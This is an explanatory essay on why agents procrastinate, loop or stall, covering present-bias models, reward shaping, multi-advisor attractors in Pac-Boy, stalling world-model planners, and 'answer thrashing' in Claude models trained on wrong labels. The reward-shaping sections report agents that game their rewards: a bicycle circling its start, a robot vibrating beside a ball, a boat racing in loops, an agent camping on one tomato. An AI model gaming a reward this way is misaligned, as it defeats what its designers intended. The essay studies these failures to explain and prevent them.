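The agent in the opening example quits because it stops thinking the task is worthwhile. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) shows that a naive agent can also leave a project unfinished while still thinking it is worthwhile, because it always plans to finish tomorrow.

Their projects have two stages, each with its own cost, and finishing brings a benefit every day from then on. Suppose the agent gives future costs and benefits half the weight of present ones (β = 1/2) and is otherwise almost perfectly patient. Delaying a stage by a day loses one day's benefit and moves the stage's cost into the future, where both count at half weight. So the agent puts off any stage that costs more than one day's benefit. If the benefit is 10 a day, the first stage costs 5 and the second costs 15, the agent completes the first stage but never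 the second, even though two days of benefit would more than cover the remaining cost. If the expensive stage came first, the agent would never start, and so would not waste the 5.

In this model, there is no limit to how much effort a naive agent might put into the first stage of a project it never finishes. A little foresight doesn't always help, since it may be enough to get the agent through the first stage but not the second. Letting the agent choose how to divide the work can also make it less likely to finish. Given 12 hours of work and a limit of 8 hours a day, a naive agent tends to leave as much as possible for the second day, which is the split most likely to result in an unfinished project.

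### Tasks as graphs

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models procrastination and abandonment together. It represents a task as a graph, in which the nodes are stages of progress and the arrows are steps with costs. At each node, the agent looks for the lowest-cost route to the goal, counting the next step in full and multiplying every later cost by β. It takes one step and then calculates again. If the goal carries a reward, the agent multiplies that by β too, and it quits when the perceived cost of the route exceeds the discounted reward.

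In one of their examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and β is one half.

- In week one, her best plan is to rest now and do one project in each of the remaining weeks. It seems to cost 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5, and the reward counts as 8.
- In week two, keeping to that plan would cost 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Resting again and doing both projects in week three seems to cost only 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she rests.
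- In week three, the two projects cost 9, which is more than 8, so she drops the course.

If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, this removes the node where the student reaches week three with nothing done. She then completes the course at a total cost of 9. A time-consistent student could never benefit from losing an option.

Kleinberg and Oren also asked how much present bias can raise the total cost for an agent that has to reach the goal eventually. Their worst case builds on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off mailing a parcel. Suppose mailing it costs 1 today and the cost grows by 50% a day. With β at one half, tomorrow's cost of 1.5 counts as 0.75, so the sender waits, and he repeats this reasoning every day. After ten days, the cost is about 58 times what it was at the start. In general, the ratio between the agent's cost and the lowest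 possible cost can grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

Kleinberg and Oren also proved a partial converse. In a large graph, the ratio can be exponential only if the graph contains a big version of Akerlof's structure, with a long chain of stages and a way from each one to the goal. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) then proved a tight limit on the ratio for graphs without that structure, which confirmed Kleinberg and Oren's conjecture that the structure is the worst case. A task designer worried about very large losses can therefore look for a long series of points at which the agent can either finish now or put it off.

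### Consistent discounting in reinforcement learning

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends Strotz's result to reinforcement learners in general environments. At each step, the agent can use a different list of weights for future rewards, with one weight for each future step. The agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a multiple of the first one over the steps still to come. In symbols, d<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup> = α<sub>k</sub>d<sub>t</sub><sup>1</sup> for all t ≥ k, where d<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup> is the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t, and α<sub>k</sub> doesn't depend on t.

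If an agent's weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the agent is consistent only if it discounts at a constant rate. An agent whose weights depend on fixed dates can also be consistent, for example if it cares equally about every step up to a fixed end date, or if it discounts hyperbolically but measures delay from a fixed starting date rather than from the present.

An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead is inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter give it the choice of leaving now for a reward of 1/2, leaving one step later for 2/3, one step after that for 3/4, and so on. At every step the agent plans to leave at the next one, so it never leaves and collects nothing. Under constant discounting, it would leave after finitely many steps. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which makes them inconsistent in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely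 causes serious trouble, because most games don't keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, can't be much more than the total change in its weights over time, so rounding errors are not a concern. For badly inconsistent agents, they consider having the agent treat its future selves as other players in a game. Such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy that no single self wants to depart from, but it may have several. The two-step agent has one in which it leaves at odd-numbered steps and another in which it leaves at even-numbered steps. Lattimore and Hutter see the possibility of several equilibria as a further reason to use consistent weights from the start.

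*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tested this on 50 Atari games, using agents with hyperbolic discounting. Of two agents that both knew the time step, the one with time-consistent weights scored higher than the one with inconsistent weights in 33 games. The advantage is moderate and based on three training runs per game, but it suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing how an agent weighs time, without changing what it is rewarded for.

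### Do language models reverse themselves?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested language models with the kind of questionnaire economists use to measure people's patience. Models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o better than an exponential one, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

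This doesn't establish that the models would abandon their plans. One option was always available immediately, so the experiment couldn't show whether the curve moves forward with the date. If it does, the model will reverse some of its choices, but Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that it won't reverse any if the curve stays fixed to one date. A direct test would offer the model the same two dated sums twice, once well in advance and once when the earlier sum falls due.

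*Artificial Finance* (2025) estimated β and δ for seven models and found them generally more patient than people in the 53 comparison countries. The median β for Google's Gemini was 1.13, so it gave the future extra weight. An agent like that would make the opposite mistake to the student's. Strotz describes this as a kind of miserliness, in which someone saves for a purchase and keeps postponing it. Four other models had a δ above 1, which *Artificial Finance* describes as making no economic sense. Valuing a reward more the later it comes is odd, but a constant δ doesn't cause reversals, even above 1.

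A model may not have a stable discount curve to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' willingness to wait did not vary in a regular way with the length of the delay and the size of the premium. If such a model reversed a choice, the cause could be noise. Poor arithmetic could also cause a reversal. *EconEvals* (2025) checks for this by giving models an interest rate in the prompt and testing whether they apply it correctly.

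A model's answers might also describe someone else's preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model was asked how it had chosen. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of humans, and it mentioned Laibson's work. Models' explanations of their answers can be wrong, but if this one was right, the questionnaire measured the model's knowledge of economics.

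Watching an agent act over several steps would be more informative. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent has up to 20 steps and can take a reward of 1 at any step or wait until the end for 2. Some agents might wait for several steps and then take the 1. Present bias wouldn't explain this apparent failure of self-control, because the larger reward gets closer with every step. If it was worth waiting for at step 5, it is worth even more at step 12, under both hyperbolic and exponential discounting. The cause would have to be something else, such as random variation in the agent's choices or, in the versions where it sees what its peers have done, imitation.

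## Two reinforcement learners: one circles, one stands still

The money-pump trader is imaginary, but researchers have trained one agent that went around in circles and another that stopped moving. They knew what each agent was rewarded for and how it learned, so the causes are much easier to establish than they would be from behavior alone.

### The bicycle that circled its starting point

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner that steers more or less at random will hardly ever reach a distant goal, so it learns little from a reward for arriving. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

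In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

Suppose the agent rides through a town with square blocks, and the goal is four blocks away. It earns 1 for each block that brings it closer to the goal and 0 for any other. It rides once around a single block.

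| Step | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Each lap earns 2 and returns the agent to where it started, so it can earn another 2. Riding straight to the goal earns 4 in total and ends the ride. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth about 5.5 and going to the goal about 3.4. A bonus of 3 for arriving would be just enough to make the direct ride better.

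The trader with cyclic preferences paid three cents per lap, whereas the bicycle agent receives a reward for each one. The agent's preferences are coherent, since it ranks every way of riding by total reward, and it loses nothing by that standard. Its designers lose out because they wanted it to reach its destination, and making it more coherent would only make it circle more reliably.

### A shaping reward that cannot pay for laps

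Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is typically higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the rewards for the four steps of the lap are now +1, +1, −1 and −1. The last two cancel the first two, so the total reward for the lap is zero.

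With γ = 0.9, the steps give rewards of 1.3, 1.2, −0.7 and −0.6, so the lap still has a positive total reward. But so does everything else the agent could do in that time, even standing still, which gives 0.4 per step. Over the whole future, the differences in total reward disappear, because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only the starting state's potential is left, with its sign reversed, which is 4 in this example.

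| From four blocks away, the agent | Total from +1 per block closer | Total from potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Circles the block forever | 5.5 | 4 |
| Rides straight to the goal | 3.4 | 4 |
| Stands still | 0 | 4 |

The shaping total is the same whatever the agent does, so only the original reward for arriving can make one policy better than another. In the general proof, which Klassen sets out, adding F lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

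This guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how easily an agent learns it. In a gridworld experiment from *RECREG* (2026), automated potential-based shaping made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. With those rewards, it is still easy to repeat the mistake made with the bicycle.

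### Similar mistakes in other agents

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists the bicycle with a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles instead of finishing the race.

A reward learned from people's judgments can have the same flaw. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained an agent to water tomatoes with a reward function fitted to preferences between examples of behavior. The true reward counted each tomato only on the first visit, but the fitted one counted a tomato every time the agent entered its square, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this, because it preserves whatever behavior the main reward favors, even when that reward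 is wrong.

In all these cases, the reward function treats a means as though it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies two circumstances that make this especially harmful. One is that the real goal gives a large reward but the agent can't reach it often. The other is that the agent can keep returning to a state that gives little reward in itself but leads to the goal. If the designer also rewards the agent for being in that state, the agent has little reason to move on.

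Checking for repeated states can miss unwanted loops and flag useful ones. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) describes a learner that remembers the states it has visited since its last reward and moves at random when it returns to one of them. The circling bicycle would never trigger a random move, because it receives a reward on every lap before any state repeats. *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead proposes penalizing an agent for repeating an action in the same state. That would stop the bicycle if the penalty outweighed the 2 it earns per lap, but it would also penalize a delivery robot whose job is to make the same round trip all day. To tell whether a lap is a mistake, one has to compare the behavior the reward encourages with what the designer wanted.

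### One advisor for each fruit

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that divide a task among several learners, called advisors. Each advisor deals with one source of reward, such as a single piece of fruit. For every available action, it reports a Q-value, its estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if the agent takes that action now. The agent adds the advisors' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

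Suppose the agent stands between two pieces of fruit, each worth 1 and one step away, and the game ends when it eats either. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Left advisor reports | Right advisor reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent stays. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it stays again and never eats, even though it could reach either fruit in a single step.

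The agent can never collect the full 1.8. The left advisor assigns 0.9 to staying because the agent could eat the left fruit one step later, and the right advisor does the same for the right fruit. Each value would be correct if the agent followed that advisor from the next step on, but it can't follow both. After one step of waiting, it can earn at most 0.9.

Laroche and colleagues call this egocentric planning and trace the error to how the agent looks ahead. It adds up each advisor's maximum value, when it should add up the advisors' values for each action and then take the maximum. The sum of the maximums is never less than the maximum of the sums, and it is greater whenever no single action is best for every advisor, so the agent overestimates the value of states where its advisors disagree.

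The agent can stall even when one kind of fruit is better than the other. If the two kinds are worth r₁ and r₂, staying scores γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent stalls whenever this is more than the larger of r₁ and r₂. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it stalls unless one fruit is worth at least nine times as much as the other.

### Attractors, and why randomness does not help

This resembles the story of Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose between food and water. The ass could break its tie by tossing a coin, but the options here are not tied, since staying scores 1.8 and going scores 1.

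Occasional random moves would end the two-fruit game, because any step left or right reaches a fruit. They are much less effective in a maze, where fruit may be several steps away and the agent can go back for what it left behind. If the agent could also go back in the two-fruit example, going left would score 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, slightly more than staying, so the agent would go left.

Laroche and colleagues place an agent two steps from each of three pieces of fruit, to its north, east and west, with a wall to its south. A step toward any one fruit takes the agent further from the other two and scores γ + 2γ³, or about 2.36 when γ = 0.9. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and scores 3γ², or 2.43, so it walks into the wall indefinitely.

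If a random move carries the agent one step north, the northern fruit is right in front of it. Eating the fruit scores 1 + 2γ⁴, about 2.31, but stepping back to the middle scores 2.43 again, so the agent turns around. It would need two random steps in a row in the same direction to get the fruit, and an observer would see it keep setting out and coming back.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. With equal weight on every advisor, a state x is an attractor if

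max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> Q<sub>j</sub>(x, a) < γ Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>a</sub> Q<sub>j</sub>(x, a),

where Q<sub>j</sub>(x, a) is the value that advisor j reports for action a. The left side is the score of the best real action, and the right side is what one step of standing still would score. An agent that has no way to stand still can leave an attractor, but it may only move on to another one. In that case it can wander among a group of attractors without ever reaching a goal.

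Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if every advisor is "progressive", meaning that no action is ever worse for it than losing a turn. This condition can hold in scheduling, where work on one job only delays the others. It fails in a maze, because walking away from a fruit is worse than waiting. It also fails when the game can end with some goals unmet, as in the two-fruit example.

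A discount factor γ of at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, also rules out attractors, provided that the agent can undo every move, moves have predictable results and no reward is negative. If there are four directions and we group the advisors by the direction each one favors, the group with the most value at stake has at least a third as much as the other three combined. Following that group therefore scores at least as well as waiting when γ is at most 1/3. Getting stuck also requires an action that keeps the agent in place, so a limit of 1/(n − 2) is enough to prevent it. With four directions, that limit is 1/2.

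### Pac-Boy stops in the middle of the maze

Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze is an 11-by-11 grid with 76 open positions, and at the start, 75 of them each have a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Pac-Boy gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it eats and −10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when it has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps.

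The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to learn about one at a time, but a fruit's advisor needs to consider only Pac-Boy's 76 possible positions. Each fruit and each ghost had its own advisor, so a typical game started with about 40. Training lasted 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round.

With a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the center of the maze and stood still. It moved only when a ghost came too close, and it dodged the ghosts perfectly. It scored barely better than a simple learner with no advisors. When the discount factor was 0.4, the same system played almost optimally, heading for nearby fruit and passing close to the ghosts without getting caught. Because 0.4 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, some states could still be attractors, but Pac-Boy could not remain stuck in them.

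Pac-Boy dodged the ghosts perfectly, which shows that it could move and had learned where they were dangerous. Its rewards also don't conflict in any deep sense, because their total ranks all possible games, and standing still is a terrible policy by that ranking. The advisors must favor different actions for Pac-Boy to stall, so conflict is part of the cause, but Pac-Boy fails only because it adds up estimates that can't all come true.

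More practice doesn't correct those estimates. Each advisor learns how much reward the agent could get by always doing what is best for that advisor, whatever the agent actually does, so hours of standing still don't count as evidence against the estimate. An observer can detect the problem by comparing predicted rewards with actual ones, because the agent predicts a large reward at every step and collects none. Another test is to remove all but one piece of fruit. With a single goal, the agent has no estimates to add together, and if properly trained it will go and get the fruit.

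### Advisors that predict what the agent will do

The drawback of lowering the discount factor is that even a little noise can hide distant rewards. At 0.4, a fruit ten steps further away counts for about 10,000 times less. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, this version of Pac-Boy could no longer reliably detect distant fruit.

Under their own remedy, "empathic" planning, each advisor estimates the reward it will get if the agent keeps choosing by the sum of all the advisors' values, rather than assuming that the agent will follow it from the next step on. In the two-fruit example, suppose the agent currently always stays. Both advisors then report 0 for staying, because the agent will never eat, and going left or right scores 1. The agent goes left. Once its policy is to go left, staying for one more step scores 0.9 from the left advisor and nothing from the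 right one, so going left is still better.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that adding up the parts' values leads to the best overall policy if each part learns by Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. If each part instead learns the best policy for itself, the overall behavior is worse. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that their method uses Sarsa-style learning to avoid this problem, known as the "illusion of control" or the attractor phenomenon.

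Adding values can therefore be correct. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) splits the return from a series of goals into one value per goal, and the sum is exact because all the values refer to the same course of action. Using Sarsa does not protect an agent from a badly chosen reward, though, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent shows.

Empathic planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if every advisor observes the full state of the game, which gives up much of the benefit of having advisors. A fruit's advisor that observes only Pac-Boy's position has no information about where the other fruit is, so it has to estimate what the agent will do next. Even with this limitation, empathic Pac-Boy learned to play almost optimally within ten rounds in the experiment, using a discount factor of 0.9, and it coped with noise of 100 times the variance better than the egocentric version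 did. But it had trouble finishing the last few pieces of fruit, because the ghosts' advisors outweighed the few remaining fruit advisors even when the ghosts were far away. The egocentric version with a discount factor of 0.4 tended to finish about 20 turns sooner.

Laroche and colleagues also tried "agnostic" advisors, which assume that the agent will move at random from the next step on. This prevents attractors, because all the advisors make the same assumption. It also makes any route near a ghost look dangerous, since an agent moving at random might run into the ghost, and this version of Pac-Boy rarely ate all the fruit.

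### How animals and robots keep from dithering

Animals face conflicts of this kind every day and rarely starve from indecision. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested the donkey's problem in mice. Each mouse was both hungry and thirsty and had two spouts within equal reach, one with liquid food and one with water. A particular smell signaled that the mouse could have a small amount of either, and it made hundreds of these choices in a session.

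The mice made the same choice many times in a row and then switched suddenly. They didn't freeze, satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate regularly, or choose at random each time. Even when hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. Its last choice predicted the next one better than the strength of the two needs did.

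The mice appeared to switch between food and water at random times. Richman and colleagues could predict a mouse's choice from its brain activity in the second before the smell arrived, and about a fifth of the neurons they recorded carried information about the choice. In their model, the brain settles into a state that favors food or water, and noise occasionally pushes it from one to the other. Random switching helps here because each state lasts long enough for the mouse to eat or drink.

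This persistence reduces the time an animal spends walking between food and water. Suppose the two are far apart, the animal has a thirst of 5.0 and a hunger of 4.9, and each sip or bite lowers the relevant need by 0.2. If it always serves the greater need, it takes one sip, walks to the food, takes one bite and walks back, and spends nearly all its time walking. If it switches only when the other need is greater by more than 1, it takes six sips before its first walk and eleven bites before its second.

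Engineers can build the same margin into a robot. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) describes a small robot whose controller imitates the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that helps to select actions. The robot behaves like a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena, with one drive that keeps it near the walls and another that sends it out to collect small cylinders. Each possible action has a strength that depends on the robot's drives and surroundings, and the robot performs the strongest one. That action gets a boost for as long as it continues. Prescott and colleagues explain that this kind of persistence prevents unnecessary switching, or "dithering", between closely matched actions.

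They then varied the level of simulated dopamine, a chemical that affects selection in the real basal ganglia. At low levels, the robot slowed down and eventually could not start moving. At high levels, losing actions interfered with the winning one, and the robot could switch more often. The robot had the same two drives throughout, so stalling and excessive switching can come from a poorly tuned selection mechanism without any change in the conflict between goals.

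A margin also makes sense when switching itself makes an agent perform worse. *A comment on the Revised Diffusion Model for Conflict tasks (RDMC)* notes that people typically respond more slowly and make more errors on the first trial after they switch tasks. An agent with this problem should stay with its current task unless the alternative is better by at least as much as the agent loses by switching. But if the margin is too large, the agent will keep doing something that is no longer worthwhile.

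A bonus for repeating the last action would not by itself stop Pac-Boy from walking into the wall, because that would earn the bonus too. But it could make random moves useful. After a chance step north in the three-fruit example, turning back scores 2.43 and going on scores 2.31, so a bonus of 0.2 for keeping the same direction would be enough to get the fruit.

### Planners that stall with only one goal

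An agent with only one goal can also stall. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) examines agents that push a block into a target position shown in a picture. Each agent uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. The agent searches for a short series of actions whose predicted outcome resembles the picture, carries out the first few, then looks again and replans.

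In 12 of the 15 pushing tasks that Lee and colleagues tried, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed in place while the model usually predicted progress. With a T-shaped block, the progress it predicted from each small group of actions was larger than the remaining error in a typical successful run, but the real progress was zero.

In most of these failures, the agent moved out slightly and then returned to where it had begun. The planner started each new search from its previous plan, so when the agent was back in the same position, the planner arrived at nearly the same plan again. Lee and colleagues examined 64 such stalls with the T-shaped block and found that in 98% of them, the model made staying look better than it was.

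This resembles Pac-Boy's stall, because both agents overestimate what they will gain by staying. But the agent here has only one goal, so removing goals can't help it, and its error lies in the world model's predictions. Randomness again has a limited effect. When Lee and colleagues used a planner that sampled new plans at random, the agent moved around, but the block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of the failures on three main tasks.

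They had more success when they corrected the model as well as the repetition. They first trained the model further on the results of its own plans. Then they either gave the planner a memory of the model's recent errors or started each search from a random plan.

| Method, with the T-shaped block | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 53% |
| Memory of errors only | 69% |
| Random starts only | 66% |
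| Further training only | 68% |
| Further training and memory | 79% |
| Further training and random starts | 76% |

If the planner evaluates actions that have just left the block in place, the memory corrects the model's prediction to show that they will do so again, which makes the planner less likely to choose that plan. A rival method that keeps retraining the model during the task reached 85%.

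The same remedies did little for failures with other causes. When Lee and colleagues colored the block red, the image encoder lost much of the information about the block's angle, so the planner largely ignored the angle. About 11% of attempts succeeded with or without the memory and further training. In a maze task, the model predicted almost perfectly what would happen if the agent stayed still, but the agent stopped where every simple plan made its score worse, even plans that brought it closer to the goal. Random starts alone reduced success in the maze from 79% to 71%.

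## Claude models that switch between two answers

The bicycle agent and Pac-Boy left no record of their reasoning. Many language models do, because they write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 includes parts of one such record, from training, in which the model contradicts its own working again and again. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

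The model was finding the area S of a triangle and had reduced the problem to −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It wrote 48, checked the multiplication, got 24, and then wrote 48 as its final answer, adding, "I keep writing 48 by accident." It corrected itself several more times, partly in capitals, and wrote that a demon had possessed it. Finally, it solved the equation again, got 24, and submitted 48.

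Anthropic uses the term "answer thrashing" for when a model oscillates between two candidate answers, often in visible distress. In one case, the model also undid its own work by submitting 48 after correctly deriving a different answer, even though it had learned nothing new in favor of 48. Anyone who saw only the submitted answer would take it for an ordinary mistake.

### How a wrong label can produce two answers

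Anthropic often saw thrashing on training problems that had the wrong answer on file. For the triangle, the stored answer, or label, was 48. Anthropic's explanation is that training taught the model to say 48 while its reasoning still led to 24. Spelled out, this would work as follows:

1. During training, the model attempts the problem, and its reward depends on whether its final answer matches the label.
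2. Attempts that end in 24 earn less than attempts that end in 48, which the model might at first reach only by a slip.
3. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so the model comes to associate this problem with 48.
4. Most other problems have correct labels and reward sound working, so the model can still solve the equation.
5. When the triangle comes up again, the working leads to 24, but the model also recognizes the problem, which pushes it toward 48 whenever it is about to write the answer.

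People make a similar mistake when they write last year's date on a form in January. They know what year it is and don't mean to write the old one, but they have had twelve months of practice. Most people get it right on the second try, though, and the model kept failing. One possible reason is that a language model chooses each word based on the text so far, so every 48 it writes may make another one more likely.

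A memorized answer does no visible harm when it is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a programming problem in which the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced parts of it exactly. Memory and reasoning both led to working code, so the model had no reason to switch back and forth between them.

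### Signs inside the model

Anthropic checked this explanation by examining the model's internal activity while it worked on the triangle problem. One tool, an attribution graph, traces an output back to the features that contributed to it, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. The graph traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had done any working. The other tool, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For one point in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

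Both results suggest that the model remembered 48 rather than miscalculating it. The wrong label is the strongest evidence because Anthropic could look it up, whereas the oracle's description is one model's interpretation of another. The graph and the oracle also cover only one transcript. Stronger tests would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then submits 24, or to change the triangle's area to 30 and see whether 48 still appears. Anthropic used similarly altered questions to check whether Mythos Preview had memorized a chart-reading test.

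Anthropic also found features related to emotion. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. A feature for admitting to slips in speech or typing was active in many thrashing transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some of them, and when the model was stuck on an integral and one approach ended in the useless equation I = I.

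### How often it happens

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. That was about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model.

The panic feature in Opus 4.6 was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes. If this estimate is comparable to the one for thrashing, the feature was active about 15 times as often as the model thrashed, so a developer who used the feature alone to look for thrashing would mostly find something else.

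Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer or finished its task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. Final answers do not reliably show how often thrashing happens, because they show no sign of it if the model recovered. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot tests of Opus 4.6, and does not expect thrashing to be common outside training in either model.

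Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over a variable name in a program, trying to write one name but producing another. Wrong labels don't account for all such cases, and Anthropic now thinks memorizing any sequence of text can have this effect, whether or not the sequence is an answer.

A third possible cause is changing a model's capabilities while it is running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to develop rival AI systems. Early prototypes did this and caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress, which Anthropic judged to be similar in kind to answer thrashing. This happened in deployed copies of Mythos 5, so the pattern isn't strictly confined to training. The released version did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes requests for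 help developing rival systems to a weaker model.

### Is this a conflict of goals?

In the published excerpts, Opus 4.6 proposes to accept 48 and move on, but out of resignation, and it gives no mathematical reason for that answer. Its last derivation is correct and leads to 24. The excerpts don't show it arguing for 48 on the guess that the answer key contained it, or altering its working to reach 48. It might have done either if it had two goals, to give the correct area and to earn the reward.

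As far as the transcript shows, the model prefers 24 to 48 throughout, so its preferences have neither a cycle nor a gap. Its written answers fail to follow that preference because a habit conflicts with its computation.

The tendency to write 48 seems more like a habit than a second goal, though Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behavior alone can't settle this, since a preference for writing 48 here would fit the behavior perfectly. Someone with a goal can usually pursue it by several routes, but this tendency seems limited to one number in one problem. The variable names also fit the habit explanation better, because it is hard to see what the model would gain from using the wrong name. If tampering with a running model can produce something similar, the pattern doesn't require a rival goal, but the similarity is weaker evidence because Anthropic does not report tracing both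 behaviors to the same mechanism.

Training did reward conflicting things. On most problems it rewarded sound reasoning, but on this one it rewarded an answer that sound reasoning could not reach. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent also had a faulty reward, but the fault affected its whole task, so it learned to ride in circles and had no reason to waver.

### Models that cannot make up their minds

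Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. The model switched between them 30 times before settling on one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows that model repeatedly announcing a final decision about a piece of code and then reconsidering it.

| Model | The two options | What keeps changing |
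|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 24 or 48 as the area of a triangle | The answer it writes, although its working gives 24 |
| Opus 5 | 1/3 or 2/5 as a probability | Its judgment of which answer is right |
| Opus 4.8 | Whether a program should also support names ending in ".local" | Its decision about what to build |

The probability problem comes closer to a conflict between standards. One answer used more of the information in the question, the other made the question better posed, and the model had no settled way to weigh these points against each other. Mr. S. had the same trouble weighing rank against pay when he chose between professorships. But he wanted both for their own sake, while the model's only goal was to answer correctly, and both of its considerations were evidence about which answer was correct.

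From Opus 4.8 on, Anthropic's system cards track "sustained uncertainty", and the later ones count a response if the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. The rate exceeded 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8 but never exceeded 4% in Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the lowest rate of the models it compares. Even these lower rates may be far above the rate of thrashing, so a high count of reversals is usually a sign of indecision and not of a memorized answer. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the model's reasoning keeps favoring the same answer.

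### What would stop it

Correcting the label would remove the cause of the triangle case without changing the model's goals. Continued training on the wrong label might also stop the oscillation, by teaching the model to write 48 without switching answers. The model would then be consistently wrong, and the most visible sign of the bad label would be gone. Penalizing the outbursts carries a similar risk, because the model might learn to omit them while the conflict between the two answers remained.

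Sustained uncertainty and swearing both declined during the training of Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not penalized the model for expressing either, so it believes that the uncertainty and frustration really fell. This inference is reasonable, but training can change how a model writes without anyone intending it.

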